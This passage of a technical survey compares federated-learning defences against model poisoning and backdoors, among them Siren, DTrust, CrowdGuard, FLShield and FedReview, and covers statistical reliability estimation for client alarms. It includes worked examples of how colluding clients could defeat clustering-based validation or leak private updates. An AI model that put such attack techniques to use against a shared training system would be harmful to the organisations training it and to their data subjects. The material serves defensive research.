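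The difference is much larger with eight malicious clients out of ten. Siren still reached at least 84%, while the median failed. Krum couldn't run because it compares each update with its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and m is the number of malicious ones, and 10 − 8 − 2 = 0.

With 50 clients, Siren again withstood both attacks at 40% and 80% malicious. With 200, it stayed close to the accuracy of training without an attack, but Guo and colleagues report no results for the other defences at that size. They also ran ten clients on CIFAR-10 with IID data, where a simple network reached 55.3% without an attack:

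| Attack | No defence | Krum | Median | Siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping, 40% malicious | 10.0 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 51.6 |
| Sign flipping, 80% malicious | 10.0 | – | 10.0 | 45.5 |
| Label flipping, 40% malicious | 34.7 | 44.7 | 37.2 | 49.8 |
| Label flipping, 80% malicious | 11.7 | – | 9.6 | 43.5 |

Much of Siren's accuracy loss when 80% of clients are malicious probably comes from lack of data, because only two honest clients are left to train the model. Krum always has this problem because it keeps only one client's update per round. Its accuracy figures with 40% malicious clients are close to Siren's with 80%, which suggests that Krum mostly kept the poison out and lost accuracy by discarding honest updates.

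Siren survives a malicious majority because the server decides who is right, whereas BaFFLe leaves that to the clients. The two honest clients only have to send models that do better on the root dataset than the malicious clients' models. A hundred examples are plenty to show the difference when the attack is crude. With that many, chance moves a measured accuracy by about three to five points, so the server won't confuse a model at 88% with one at 30%.

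Subtler attacks are harder to catch this way. The 10-point tolerance lets through any update that makes the model get fewer than ten more of the 100 examples wrong. With ten classes, the root dataset contains about ten cars and perhaps none with a racing stripe. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that makes the model misclassify chosen images. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, the attack failed under Siren, and the final model had an accuracy of 65.5%. Under the median, the attack succeeded completely, though accuracy was 67.7%. But the attackers had scaled up their updates so that averaging would not dilute them, which probably made them easier to detect.

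In another experiment, the server had no defence for the first ten rounds, while 40% of clients flipped the signs of their updates. Of the three defences, only Siren restored the model afterwards. This was probably because clients stopped using the global model and improved their own from round to round until the server could build on them. Going back one round wouldn't have been enough, because the previous global model was bad too.

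Siren's results might be worse elsewhere, because Guo and colleagues chose its settings using the same three attacks they tested it on, and the root dataset came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Krum and the median were at a disadvantage because they have no root dataset. FLTrust does have one and would have been a fairer comparison, but Guo and colleagues report no results for it, although they describe it among the baseline defences.

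### Does the server still need alarms?

A server with trusted test data can test every update itself. *GuardFed* (2025) lists two defences, FLEvaluate and Class-Balanced FL, that do this without client reports. Siren's server waits for an alarm, which saves very little computing. Testing ten models on 100 images takes 1,000 predictions, while each client trains on about 6,000 images five times in the same round. Waiting also lets the first poisoned update into the global model untested.

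The best argument for alarms is that clients have data the server lacks, but Siren makes little use of this. Suppose an attack ruins a rare class that makes up 1% of the data. The root dataset contains about one example of it. Three clients have hundreds, notice the problem and raise alarms. On the root dataset, their models score 88% and those of the silent clients 87%. The root dataset has too few examples of the class to reveal the damage, so the server concludes that the alarms are false, discards the three clients' updates and adds to their penalty counts.

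The remaining benefit is the protection clients get from falling back on their own models. The recovery experiment suggests this could be quite valuable, but it doesn't require clients to tell the server anything.

Running Siren once as designed and once with the server testing all updates in every round could measure what the alarms contribute. Guo and colleagues report no such comparison. They removed the angle test and varied the penalties, but never removed the alarms. They also don't report what the malicious clients' alarms were, or compare attackers that stay silent with attackers that raise false alarms. The experiments show that Siren as a whole withstands several attacks, but not that the clients' reports are the reason.

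### Siren+: alarms when updates are noisy

The reason to use alarms is clearer when the server can't learn much from the updates. *Siren+* (Guo et al., 2024) combines alarms with local differential privacy, in which clients add random noise to what they send so that it reveals little about any single example in their data. The noise also hides poisoning from defences that inspect updates.

This can make the angle test little better than chance. Suppose two identical updates each have a million parameters and a total length of 1, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every parameter. The noise in each update then has a length of about 100, far larger than the original update. The two noisy updates have a 46% chance of pointing more than 90 degrees apart.

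Guo and colleagues point out that this noise doesn't interfere with the alarms. A client tests the global model on its own unaltered data and sends a single bit. The noise can still affect alarms indirectly, because the global model is an average of noisy updates, and averaging ten clients' updates reduces the noise only to about a third. A client that compares the global model with its own noise-free model may therefore mistake noise for poisoning.

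An exact alarm also reveals something about the client's private test data, even if the client adds noise to its updates. Clients could limit this leak by sometimes flipping the alarm bit at random. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), a client would send its true answer 73% of the time. A hit rate of 0.8 would then fall to 0.64 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 would rise to 0.32, so the gap between them would shrink from 0.70 to 0.32. Without this protection, the leak grows over hundreds of rounds, though one bit per round may be little enough to accept.

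*DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong) combines privacy with protection against poisoning without using alarms. It relies on client momentum, a running average of each client's updates over past rounds. Averaging partly cancels out random noise, so a client that keeps pushing in the same direction stands out more clearly.

### DTrust: clients back their alarms with data

A client that notices something the server's data can't show could send the evidence with its alarm. *CELEST* (Ongun, Boboila and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a defence called DTrust. In the CELEST system, organisations jointly train a model to recognise malware from records of web traffic. Attackers try to make the model accept a particular kind of malicious traffic as harmless.

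Each client keeps a small "trust dataset" and tests every global model on it. The client compares the current loss L with the lowest loss so far, L_min:

loss impact = (L − L_min) / L_min

If the lowest loss was 0.20 and the current loss is 0.50, the impact is 1.5. When the impact exceeds a set limit, the client alerts the server, names the round with the best model and sends its trust dataset.

The server first checks that the data are genuine, using services such as VirusTotal, which collects verdicts on suspicious files and web addresses. It then confirms that the earlier model does well on these data and the current model does badly. To find the client responsible, it rebuilds the global model with one client left out at a time. Suppose the loss stays at 0.49 without client 3 but drops to 0.22 without client 7. Including client 7 more than doubles the loss, so the server removes client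 7 and its updates. It also asks client 7 to investigate, since an organisation may not know that someone has compromised its systems.

Leaving out one client at a time could fail when several attackers work together, because the remaining attackers keep the loss high whichever one is left out. In the experiments, DTrust still coped with five attackers among 30 clients. Ongun and colleagues created the clients by dividing up the networks of two universities. Five honest "helper" clients had correctly labelled examples of the malicious traffic. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection quality where 1 is perfect.

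| Traffic the attackers tried to hide | No defence | DTrust | No poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Attack on home routers | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Exploit of ThinkPHP, a web framework | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DTrust detected each attack in fewer than four half-hour rounds. Limiting the size of updates, a common and simpler defence, didn't stop the data-theft attack, and the score still fell to 0.11.

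An alarm backed by data is far more credible than one that is just a single bit. To raise a false alarm, a client would need genuine examples on which an earlier model did well and the current one does badly. A dishonest client might search its records for examples that fit, but it doesn't see the other clients' updates, so it would struggle to frame a particular rival. But Ongun and colleagues didn't test false alarms. They assume that most organisations act in good faith and want to help, which is more plausible for a few universities than for thousands of anonymous phone users.

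A client that shares data to support its report gives up some privacy. Web records are sensitive, and CELEST aims to share as few of them as possible. A client can reveal less about its users by filling its trust dataset with known malicious traffic instead of ordinary browsing. A hospital could not do this, because its evidence would be labelled scans of patients. The server also could not use a public service to check those labels. If an honest client's report is mistaken, it has exposed its data without any benefit.

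DTrust also needs to see individual updates, so it doesn't work with secure aggregation. Ongun and colleagues suggest that with secure aggregation the server could still go back to an earlier model, but it could no longer identify the attacker.

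## CrowdGuard and FLShield: finding the dishonest validators

A BaFFLe validator sends one bit per round, and the server can't tell a false bit from a true one by looking at it. CrowdGuard and FLShield have each validator judge many contributions, so the server receives a row of judgements from each validator. The server can compare these rows and throw out any that look manipulated before it decides which updates to use. It then removes only the suspicious updates and keeps the rest of the round's work, which BaFFLe would discard.

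### What to validate and whom to believe

In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) named the two problems that such a system has to solve. The "validation subject dilemma" is about what to validate. Individual updates leak private data, but if validators check the global model instead, an attacker can stop training by poisoning it in every round. The "validation integrity dilemma" is about which validators to believe, since the server has no trusted data for checking their reports and honest validators with different data also disagree.

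FLShield deals with the first dilemma by showing validators only mixtures of updates. CrowdGuard, the defence by Rieger and colleagues that outperformed BaFFLe in their test, sends the individual models to validators' machines but prevents the machines' owners from looking at them. Both systems decide whom to believe by looking for reports that don't fit with the majority's.

### CrowdGuard: testing models inside enclaves

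A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read what is inside. Before sending anything to an enclave, a remote party can check which program it is running, a step known as attestation. In CrowdGuard the server and every validating client have an enclave, and a round runs as follows:

1. Each client trains a model and sends it, encrypted, to the server's enclave.
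2. The server's enclave passes all the models on to the validating clients' enclaves.
3. Each client's enclave runs every model on that client's data and compares their hidden layers.
4. Statistical tests turn the comparison into one vote per model.
5. The server's enclave combines the votes, drops the rejected models and averages the rest.

Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor always alters some of a neural network's hidden layers, the stages between the input and the final prediction, even if it leaves ordinary predictions unchanged. They also argue that these changes are visible on images without the trigger.

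For each image and layer, the enclave measures how far a model's output is from the global model's. It divides this distance by the same distance for the validator's own model, subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. Suppose the distance is 0.20 for the validator's own model, 0.22 for another honest model and 0.30 for a poisoned one. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.5, so the scores are 0.01 and 0.25. The enclave then averages the scores for each class. It does the calculation twice, once with a distance that reflects the size of a change and once with a distance that reflects its direction.

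It then reduces each model's scores to a single number, using principal component analysis to find the combination of scores along which the models differ most. The median model should come from an honest client, since attackers are a minority. If no model is poisoned, the numbers should be spread similarly above and below the median. The enclave tests whether the two sides differ in mean, variance or shape, and also looks for outliers. If it finds a significant difference, it divides the models into two groups, votes against the smaller group and repeats the tests on the rest. Repeating the tests helps when attackers plant several backdoors in the same round.

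The enclave keeps the models secret from the validator and prevents it from changing the test, but can't ensure that the test data are genuine. A malicious client can feed its enclave mislabelled or invented images, and the attested program will compute a misleading vote from them. Rieger and colleagues therefore assume that a malicious client can produce any vote it likes. They also assume that nobody can break into an enclave, although researchers have extracted cryptographic keys from real ones. A client that broke into its enclave could read every other client's model.

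### How clustering exposes a bloc

Suppose six clients each submit a model and vote on all six, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm. Clients don't test their own models and automatically give them a 0. Clients 5 and 6 collude, submitting poisoned models and raising alarms on the other four. Client 4 is honest but fails to notice that model 6 is poisoned.

| Validator | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 (poisoned) | Model 6 (poisoned) |
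|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (colluding) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (colluding) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a simple majority vote, model 6 would get three alarms out of six, too few to reject it. CrowdGuard's server compares whole rows instead. Row 4 differs from rows 1 to 3 in one place, while the colluders' rows differ from row 4 in five places and from rows 1 to 3 in all six. The server divides the rows into two clusters and keeps the larger one, which contains clients 1 to 4. It then corrects client 4's mistake by adopting the most common row in that cluster, 000011, and so rejects only the two poisoned models.

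This depends on an honest majority, as BaFFLe's vote does. If clients 3 and 4 also lied and poisoned their models, the four liars would form the larger cluster. The server would then discard the two honest rows, reject the two clean models and average the four poisoned ones.

When data are non-IID, a colluding bloc can also win as a minority. Suppose the backdoor leaves traces only on images of cars, and only clients 1 and 2 have such images. The colluders stay silent, while clients 3 and 4 don't notice the poisoning and each mistake an unusual honest model for a poisoned one.

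| Validator | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 (poisoned) | Model 6 (poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (colluding) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (colluding) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rows 3 and 4 each differ from the colluders' rows by one vote and from rows 1 and 2 by three, so the larger cluster consists of clients 3 to 6. The colluders' rows are the only identical ones in that cluster, so two of the six clients decide the result. The server discards the only two correct reports and accepts both poisoned models. A simple majority vote would also have accepted both models.

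### CrowdGuard's results

Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In the standard setup, 9 of 20 clients were malicious, and each client had 2,560 images. They also varied how the data were divided, including a case where no two clients shared a class, and tested with up to 49 malicious clients out of 100. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 80% of the inputs meant to trigger it. With CrowdGuard, it worked on none, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 62%, the same as without an attack. The median also blocked the backdoor, but accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

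In all but one setting, CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and rejected no clean ones. The exception was the first round, when the global model was still random. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but according to the results table, it rejected every one. Either way, the backdoor didn't take hold. However, the main comparison covers only one round of training.

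Attackers who knew the defence did no better. Some trained their models to stay close to the global model, some imitated the hidden layers of an honest model, and others split up and poisoned different shares of their data. Rieger and colleagues think these attacks failed mainly because an attacker can't see the data on which other clients will test its model.

The researchers also tested the clustering with altered votes. In one test, the nine malicious clients reported none of the nine poisoned models, and two of the eleven honest validators each missed a different one. A majority vote accepted those two models because only ten of the 20 clients reported each of them, while CrowdGuard rejected all nine. CrowdGuard needed both of its steps. Looking only for the most common row of votes failed in this test, and clustering alone failed when half of the malicious clients voted to accept every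 model and the other half voted to reject every model.

The bloc was fairly easy to spot here because the silent rows differed from a correct row in nine places. An attacker could make the bloc much harder to spot by poisoning only one model and having eight accomplices train honestly but not report it. Their rows would then differ from a correct row in one place. If two of the eleven honest validators also missed the poisoned model, eleven rows would be silent and nine correct, and the server would accept the model. Rieger and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients but describe no test in which most of them lied without poisoning a model.

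Validating 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds in an enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor without one. That is short compared with training time. Communication is a bigger burden, because sending 20 models to each of 20 clients takes 400 transfers per round. A few hospitals could manage that, but 1,000 clients would need a million transfers. The server could use only some clients as validators, but it might then pick a malicious majority.

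### FLShield: mixtures and losses by class

FLShield doesn't need enclaves on the clients' machines. The server combines updates into "representative models" and sends these to the validators. One version of FLShield sorts similar updates into clusters and averages each cluster. The other makes one mixture for each client, 25% from the client's own update and 75% from updates that point in a similar direction.

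Suppose client A's update has a similarity of 0.8 to B's, 0.2 to C's and −0.5 to D's, and all four updates have the same length. D gets no weight because its update points the other way. B and C share 75% of the mixture in proportion to their similarity to A, so A's mixture is 25% A, 60% B and 15% C. Poisoned updates tend to resemble one another, so they mostly end up in the same mixtures. Kabir and colleagues recommend a separate mixture for each client when there are few clients, and clusters when there are many, because making and testing a mixture for every client takes more computing.

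Each validator reports the "loss impact per class" of every mixture it tests:

impact on class c = loss of the old global model on class c − loss of the mixture on class c

A positive impact is an improvement. The validator averages over 10 to 30 of its own examples of the class. If it has fewer than 10, it leaves the entry blank and the server estimates the missing value from the other reports. For a rare class, the server therefore relies heavily on the few validators that can report on it.

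Reporting each class separately makes honest reports easier to compare. If one client's data are half cars and another's are half birds, they would disagree about a mixture's overall loss but should roughly agree about its loss on cars. Kabir and colleagues checked this with ten groups of clients, each with a different main class. The average distance between two honest reports was nearly the same within a group (0.0126) as between groups (0.0128).

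### The filter and the ranking

The server treats each validator's full set of figures as one point and uses a standard outlier detector to discard points far from the rest. This is meant to remove reports that malicious validators have tailored to favour poisoned mixtures.

For each mixture, the server averages the remaining reports class by class and uses the lowest class average as the score. Suppose an honest mixture improves all ten classes by 0.08, while a poisoned one improves nine classes by 0.12 but makes cars worse by 0.20. The poisoned mixture has the higher average across classes, 0.088, but its score is −0.20, compared with 0.08 for the honest mixture. In a label-flipping test on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked class was 83.6% when the server scored by the lowest class and 73.0% when it scored by the average across classes.

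The server keeps the top half of the mixtures, limits the size of the individual updates that went into them, and averages those updates. Averaging the mixtures instead would be riskier because even a good mixture can contain some poison. When Kabir and colleagues tried it, malicious updates made up only 8.6% of the accepted mixtures, yet the backdoor worked 51% of the time.

Keeping only the top-ranked half is safe as long as attackers are a minority and rank at the bottom, but it also discards honest updates. With one mixture per client and 40 attackers among 100 clients, it discards 10 of the 60 honest updates even if the ranking is perfect. When nobody attacks, it discards 50 of 100. The discarded updates may well come from clients with unusual data, whose updates the model needs most.

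### FLShield against attackers who know it

Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and loan records divided by US state. Usually 40% of the clients were malicious. The table shows the attacks' success rates in percent. In the distributed backdoor, each attacker plants a different part of the trigger.

| Defence | Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | Distributed backdoor, CIFAR-10 |
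|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 42.1 | 66.3 |
| FLTrust | 21.0 | 35.3 | 20.2 |
| FLShield, clusters | 5.4 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| FLShield, one mixture per client | 6.4 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| All attackers removed | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

FLShield did about as well as removing every attacker by hand. It also cut the Southwest Airlines backdoor's success rate from 85.7% to below 10%. It may have caught the attack because an attacker that trains on more backdoor examples trains on fewer clean ones, so its update improves the ordinary classes less. In tests with the distributed backdoor, attackers could rank in the top half by using very few backdoor examples, but with fewer than 8 in a batch of 64 the attack was too weak to matter. On the loan data, the version with one mixture per client did noticeably worse against the distributed backdoor.

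The FLShield experiments, unlike those on BaFFLe, included validators that lied skilfully. In one attack, they searched for figures that would promote poisoned mixtures while staying close to honest reports. In another, they computed their true figures and changed them as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, FLShield still removed at least 90% of poisoned updates, and the backdoor worked at most 2.5% of the time. Without the filter, FLShield removed only 10% of poisoned updates in a label-flipping attack. Kabir and colleagues report no figures for running time or communication.

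### A retest with much worse results

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, compared FLShield with their own defence and six others. They used 20 clients with non-IID data, of which only four were malicious, and three kinds of backdoor attack. FLShield barely helped:

| Dataset | Attack success without defence | Attack success with FLShield | Attackers FLShield detected |
|---|---|---|---|
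| MNIST | 99.7% | 99.6% | 6–26% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.1% | 64.2% | 7–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 76.0% | 12–13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 73.1% | 26–33% |

The success rates are averages over the three attacks, and the last column gives the range across them. FLShield did stop one attack on Fashion-MNIST almost completely. The attackers poisoned 30% of their data, which should have made them easy to detect according to Kabir and colleagues' reasoning.

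On CIFAR-10, FLShield wrongly rejected between 5% and 9% of honest clients and caught few attackers, so it rejected at most a tenth of all updates. The version with one mixture per client always rejects half, so Abacha and colleagues may have run the version with clusters, which can reject very few clients if the low-ranked clusters are small. Kabir and colleagues had warned that this version may mix honest and malicious updates when there are few clients, which could explain why it missed so many attackers. The comparison also comes from the developers of a rival defence, who describe FLShield's validators as trusted although FLShield doesn't assume that they are.

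Even so, the retest is a serious warning. The defence removed nearly every attacker in its developers' tests but missed most of them in the retest, even though the share of malicious clients was half as large. The retest didn't include CrowdGuard.

### FedReview: combining rankings

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method. After ten clients have trained, the server picks ten others as reviewers and sends them the updates. Each reviewer measures the loss of every update on its own training data, ranks the updates from worst to best and estimates how many are poisoned.

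To make the estimate, the reviewer counts the updates whose loss is unusually far above the median. Suppose the ten losses are 0.50, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 2.0 and 2.4. The median is 0.57 and the typical distance from it is about 0.045, so the reviewer counts every loss above 0.615. That gives three suspicious updates, but the one with a loss of 0.62 is probably honest. The rule tends to overcount because, by definition, about half of the losses are further from the median than the typical distance. Even without an attack, roughly a quarter of the updates will usually be above the limit.

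The server takes the median of the reviewers' counts. If the median is three, each reviewer's three worst-ranked updates each get one vote, and the server removes the three updates with the most votes. A malicious reviewer can submit a false ranking, but a single absurd count or ranking has little effect.

Zheng and colleagues tested FedReview against an attack in which 20% of clients push the model in the opposite direction to the honest updates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 84.6% with FedReview, 66.2% with the best of the other defences and 10% with no defence. Without an attack, it was 87.8% with or without FedReview, so discarding some honest updates did little harm. But the attack they tested is crude, and the published experiments don't include backdoors.

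Zheng and colleagues also calculate that honest reviewers will equal or outnumber malicious ones more than 99% of the time, but this includes ties. Honest reviewers lack a majority in about 2.5% of draws, as in the earlier BaFFLe example, or probably two or three times in 100 rounds.

### The privacy cost of showing updates

FedReview sends updates to reviewers without any protection. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, at least one of the ten reviewers is malicious in about 90% of rounds, and that reviewer sees every update. Kabir and colleagues tested a known reconstruction attack that such a reviewer could use. It recovered some training images quite closely from a single client's update, but produced nothing recognisable from FLShield's mixtures.

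But mixing protects some clients better than others. A client with very unusual data may end up in a cluster of its own, and then the mixture is just its update. If all the other clients in its cluster are attackers, they can subtract their own updates from the average and recover the honest client's. In the version with one mixture per client, ten mixtures of the same ten updates are like ten equations with ten unknowns, so a validator that saw them all and could work out the weights could solve for each update. Kabir and colleagues describe no attack that combines mixtures in this way.

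Cryptography can hide the updates completely. In *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), clients split their updates and some of their test data into random-looking pieces and distribute them among several computers. Together, these computers calculate how accurate each update is on other clients' data, without any of them seeing the updates, the data or the scores. This works as long as fewer than half of the computers are dishonest.

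A client can still submit misleading test data, so Choi and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which malicious validators give every poisoned update the highest possible score and every honest one the lowest. If m clients are malicious, the system judges each update on the data of 2m + 1 randomly chosen clients, so most of those clients are honest. It drops the m/2 highest and m/2 lowest scores and averages the rest. With ten malicious clients, it would use 21 scores and drop five from each end. This usually removes all the false scores, because on average only about two of the 21 clients will be malicious.

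With 10 of 100 clients malicious, the model reached about 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. Four simpler checks, each facing an attack tailored to it, left accuracy below 30%. The attacks were designed to reduce the model's overall accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would catch a backdoor.

### Lying costs nothing

An FLShield validator sets aside 30% of its data for testing and gets no reward for an accurate report. The server may filter out a false report for that round, but it doesn't punish the client, which can submit another the next time it is a validator. CrowdGuard and FedReview don't reward or punish validators either. CrowdGuard makes it harder for validators to skip the work, because the enclave has to run the test before it can send a vote, though a client could give it very little data.

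None of the three systems uses a validator's past reports to judge its new ones. Zheng and colleagues see this as an advantage, since clients can leave and rejoin under a different name. Kabir and colleagues even assume that attackers create a new fake client after each attack, so the server could never use a bad record against them. Where clients keep the same identity, as hospitals and banks do, the server could learn over many rounds which of them report reliably.

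## The Dawid–Skene model: estimating each client's reliability from its reports

A server can use statistical methods to learn which clients report reliably and give their reports more weight. These methods come from medicine and from crowdsourcing, where companies that don't know the correct labels for a set of items pay many people online to label the same items.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

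The obvious score is the share of a client's reports that are correct. If attackers poison a share p of rounds, this is

accuracy = p · h + (1 − p) · (1 − f)

With p = 5%, this gives the earlier result that the lazy client, which never raises an alarm, beats the useful one with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1. With p = 50%, the useful client would win by 85% to 50%. It wins only if attackers poison more than one round in nine, so the ranking depends on how often they attack as well as on the clients.

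*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) proposes the score (h − f)², which doesn't depend on p. The difference h − f is 0.7 for the useful client and 0 for the lazy one. It is also 0 for a client that raises alarms in a random 30% of rounds, because then h and f are both 0.3.

The score squares the difference because reports from a client that consistently lies are still informative. If the useful client always reported the opposite of what it found, it would have h = 0.2 and f = 0.9. The difference would be −0.7, and the score would still be 0.49. If this pattern were known, the server could reverse the client's reports.

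### The model and how to fit it

The server can't count a client's hits and false alarms without knowing which rounds attackers poisoned. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same problem in patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be available.

Applied to poisoning reports, their model has three parts. Each round has a hidden truth, which is "poisoned" with probability p and "clean" otherwise. Each client has its own h and f, which stay the same from round to round. Clients' errors are conditionally independent given the truth, so in a poisoned round, whether one client misses the attack doesn't affect the chance that another does.

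If the server knew the truth, it could calculate every h and f, and if it knew every h and f, it could work out the probable truth. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. For each round, guess the probability μ that it was poisoned. Raykar and Yu start with the share of clients that raised an alarm.
2. Set p to the average μ. For each client's h, add up μ over the rounds in which it raised an alarm and divide by the sum of μ over all rounds. For f, do the same with 1 − μ.
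3. Recalculate each μ with Bayes' rule: μ = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b). Here a is the probability of the round's reports if it was poisoned. It is the product of h for every client that raised an alarm and 1 − h for every silent one. The probability if the round was clean, b, uses f instead.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The table shows one iteration for four clients and six rounds, with 1 for an alarm.

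| Round | A | B | C | D | Starting μ | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The starting values of μ add up to 1.75 over the six rounds, so p = 1.75/6 = 0.29. Client A raised alarms in rounds 1 and 4, where μ adds up to 1.25, so its h is 1.25/1.75 = 0.71. Its f is 0.75/4.25 = 0.18. B has the same values, and C has h = 0.71 and f = 0.41. D never raised an alarm, so both of its rates are 0.

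In round 1, a is then about 0.146 and b about 0.018, which gives a new μ of 0.77. D's silence multiplies both a and b by 1, so it doesn't affect the result. In the next iteration, A and B improve to h = 0.89 and f = 0.08, while C worsens to h = 0.57 and f = 0.47. Eventually A and B approach perfect scores and C approaches a coin toss, although six rounds are little evidence for such extreme estimates.

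Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" method, but it can get stuck on a solution that is only better than its close neighbours. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this by working directly from how often clients' reports coincide. With reports coded as 0 and 1, the covariance between clients i and j is

Cov(i, j) = p(1 − p) · (hᵢ − fᵢ) · (hⱼ − fⱼ)

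Three clients provide three such equations, enough to solve for each client's h − f. Suppose p is 0.2 and the covariances are 0.0672 for A and B, 0.0560 for A and C, and 0.0480 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.0784, which is 0.16 times the square of A's h − f. The square is therefore 0.49, so A's h − f is 0.7. A's overall alarm rate then gives its h and f separately.

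A server that doesn't know p can estimate it from how the reports of three clients vary together. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) uses a related calculation to choose the starting point for EM. This worked better than a random start and achieves the best possible accuracy. All these guarantees depend on reporters following the model, which an attacker has no reason to do.

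### From estimates to a weighted vote

Dividing p · a by (1 − p) · b gives the odds that a round is poisoned. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

ln(odds) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + the weights of all the reports

An alarm has the weight ln(h/f), and silence has the weight ln((1 − h)/(1 − f)), which is negative for any client that does better than chance.

Suppose p is 0.2, so the sum starts at ln(0.25) = −1.39. A client with h = 0.9 and f = 0.05 raises an alarm, which adds ln(18) = 2.89. Two clients with h = 0.6 and f = 0.3 are silent, and each adds ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56. The total is about 0.38, so the odds that the model is poisoned are 1.47 to 1, a probability of 59.5%, even though two of the three clients are silent.

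Weighting could help a lot in the earlier BaFFLe example, in which only four of ten validators had pictures of cars and equal votes caught the backdoor 24% of the time. The other six had h = f, so their reports would get zero weight. If p is 5% and the server rejects any model that is more likely poisoned than clean, it needs alarms from three of the four useful validators. It would then catch the backdoor 82% of the time and reject only 0.4% of clean models.

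The server may want a different limit. If accepting a poisoned model is nine times as bad as discarding a clean one, it should reject any model with more than a 10% probability of being poisoned.

The improvement to 82% requires the server to know each validator's h for a backdoor in cars, but the standard model has only one h per client. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that Dawid and Skene implicitly assume a worker performs equally well on all items of the same class, and the class "poisoned" includes very different attacks. Suppose a client catches 95% of sign-flipping attacks but raises alarms on only 10% of backdoored models, the same rate as on clean models. If nine in ten past attacks were sign flips, its estimated h is 0.865. When the client raises no alarm, the server will then divide the odds of poisoning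 by almost seven, even if the attack is a backdoor that the client can't detect.

One remedy from crowdsourcing is to divide the cases into groups and estimate reliability separately for each group. A server could do this for known kinds of attack, but it would have no estimate for a new kind.

### Spot checks and the beta distribution

The server can estimate h and f more directly if it learns the truth about some cases. Raykar and Yu describe how the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower mixed in items with known labels to test its workers. A federated server could send out a model that it had poisoned itself, or check the reports from a past round after discovering an attack in it.

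The server represents what it learns about h from such spot checks as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts. Both counts start at 1, which treats all values as equally likely. Each hit adds 1 to the first count, and each miss adds 1 to the second. The server estimates h as the first count divided by the sum of the two. For f, it keeps a separate pair of counts for false alarms and correct silences.

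| Spot checks | Counts | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 poisoned models, 8 hits | 9 and 3 | h = 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| 100 poisoned models, 80 hits | 81 and 21 | h = 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 5 poisoned models, 4 hits | 5 and 2 | h = 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| 95 clean models, 10 false alarms | 11 and 86 | f = 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

After ten checks, the client could still be little better than a coin toss at noticing poisoning. The last two rows show typical results from checking 100 randomly chosen rounds if attackers poison 5% of them. The server could estimate f fairly well but would have very little information about h. Checking 100 poisoned models this way would take about 2,000 rounds. Staging attacks is faster, but it measures h only for the kinds of attack the server stages.

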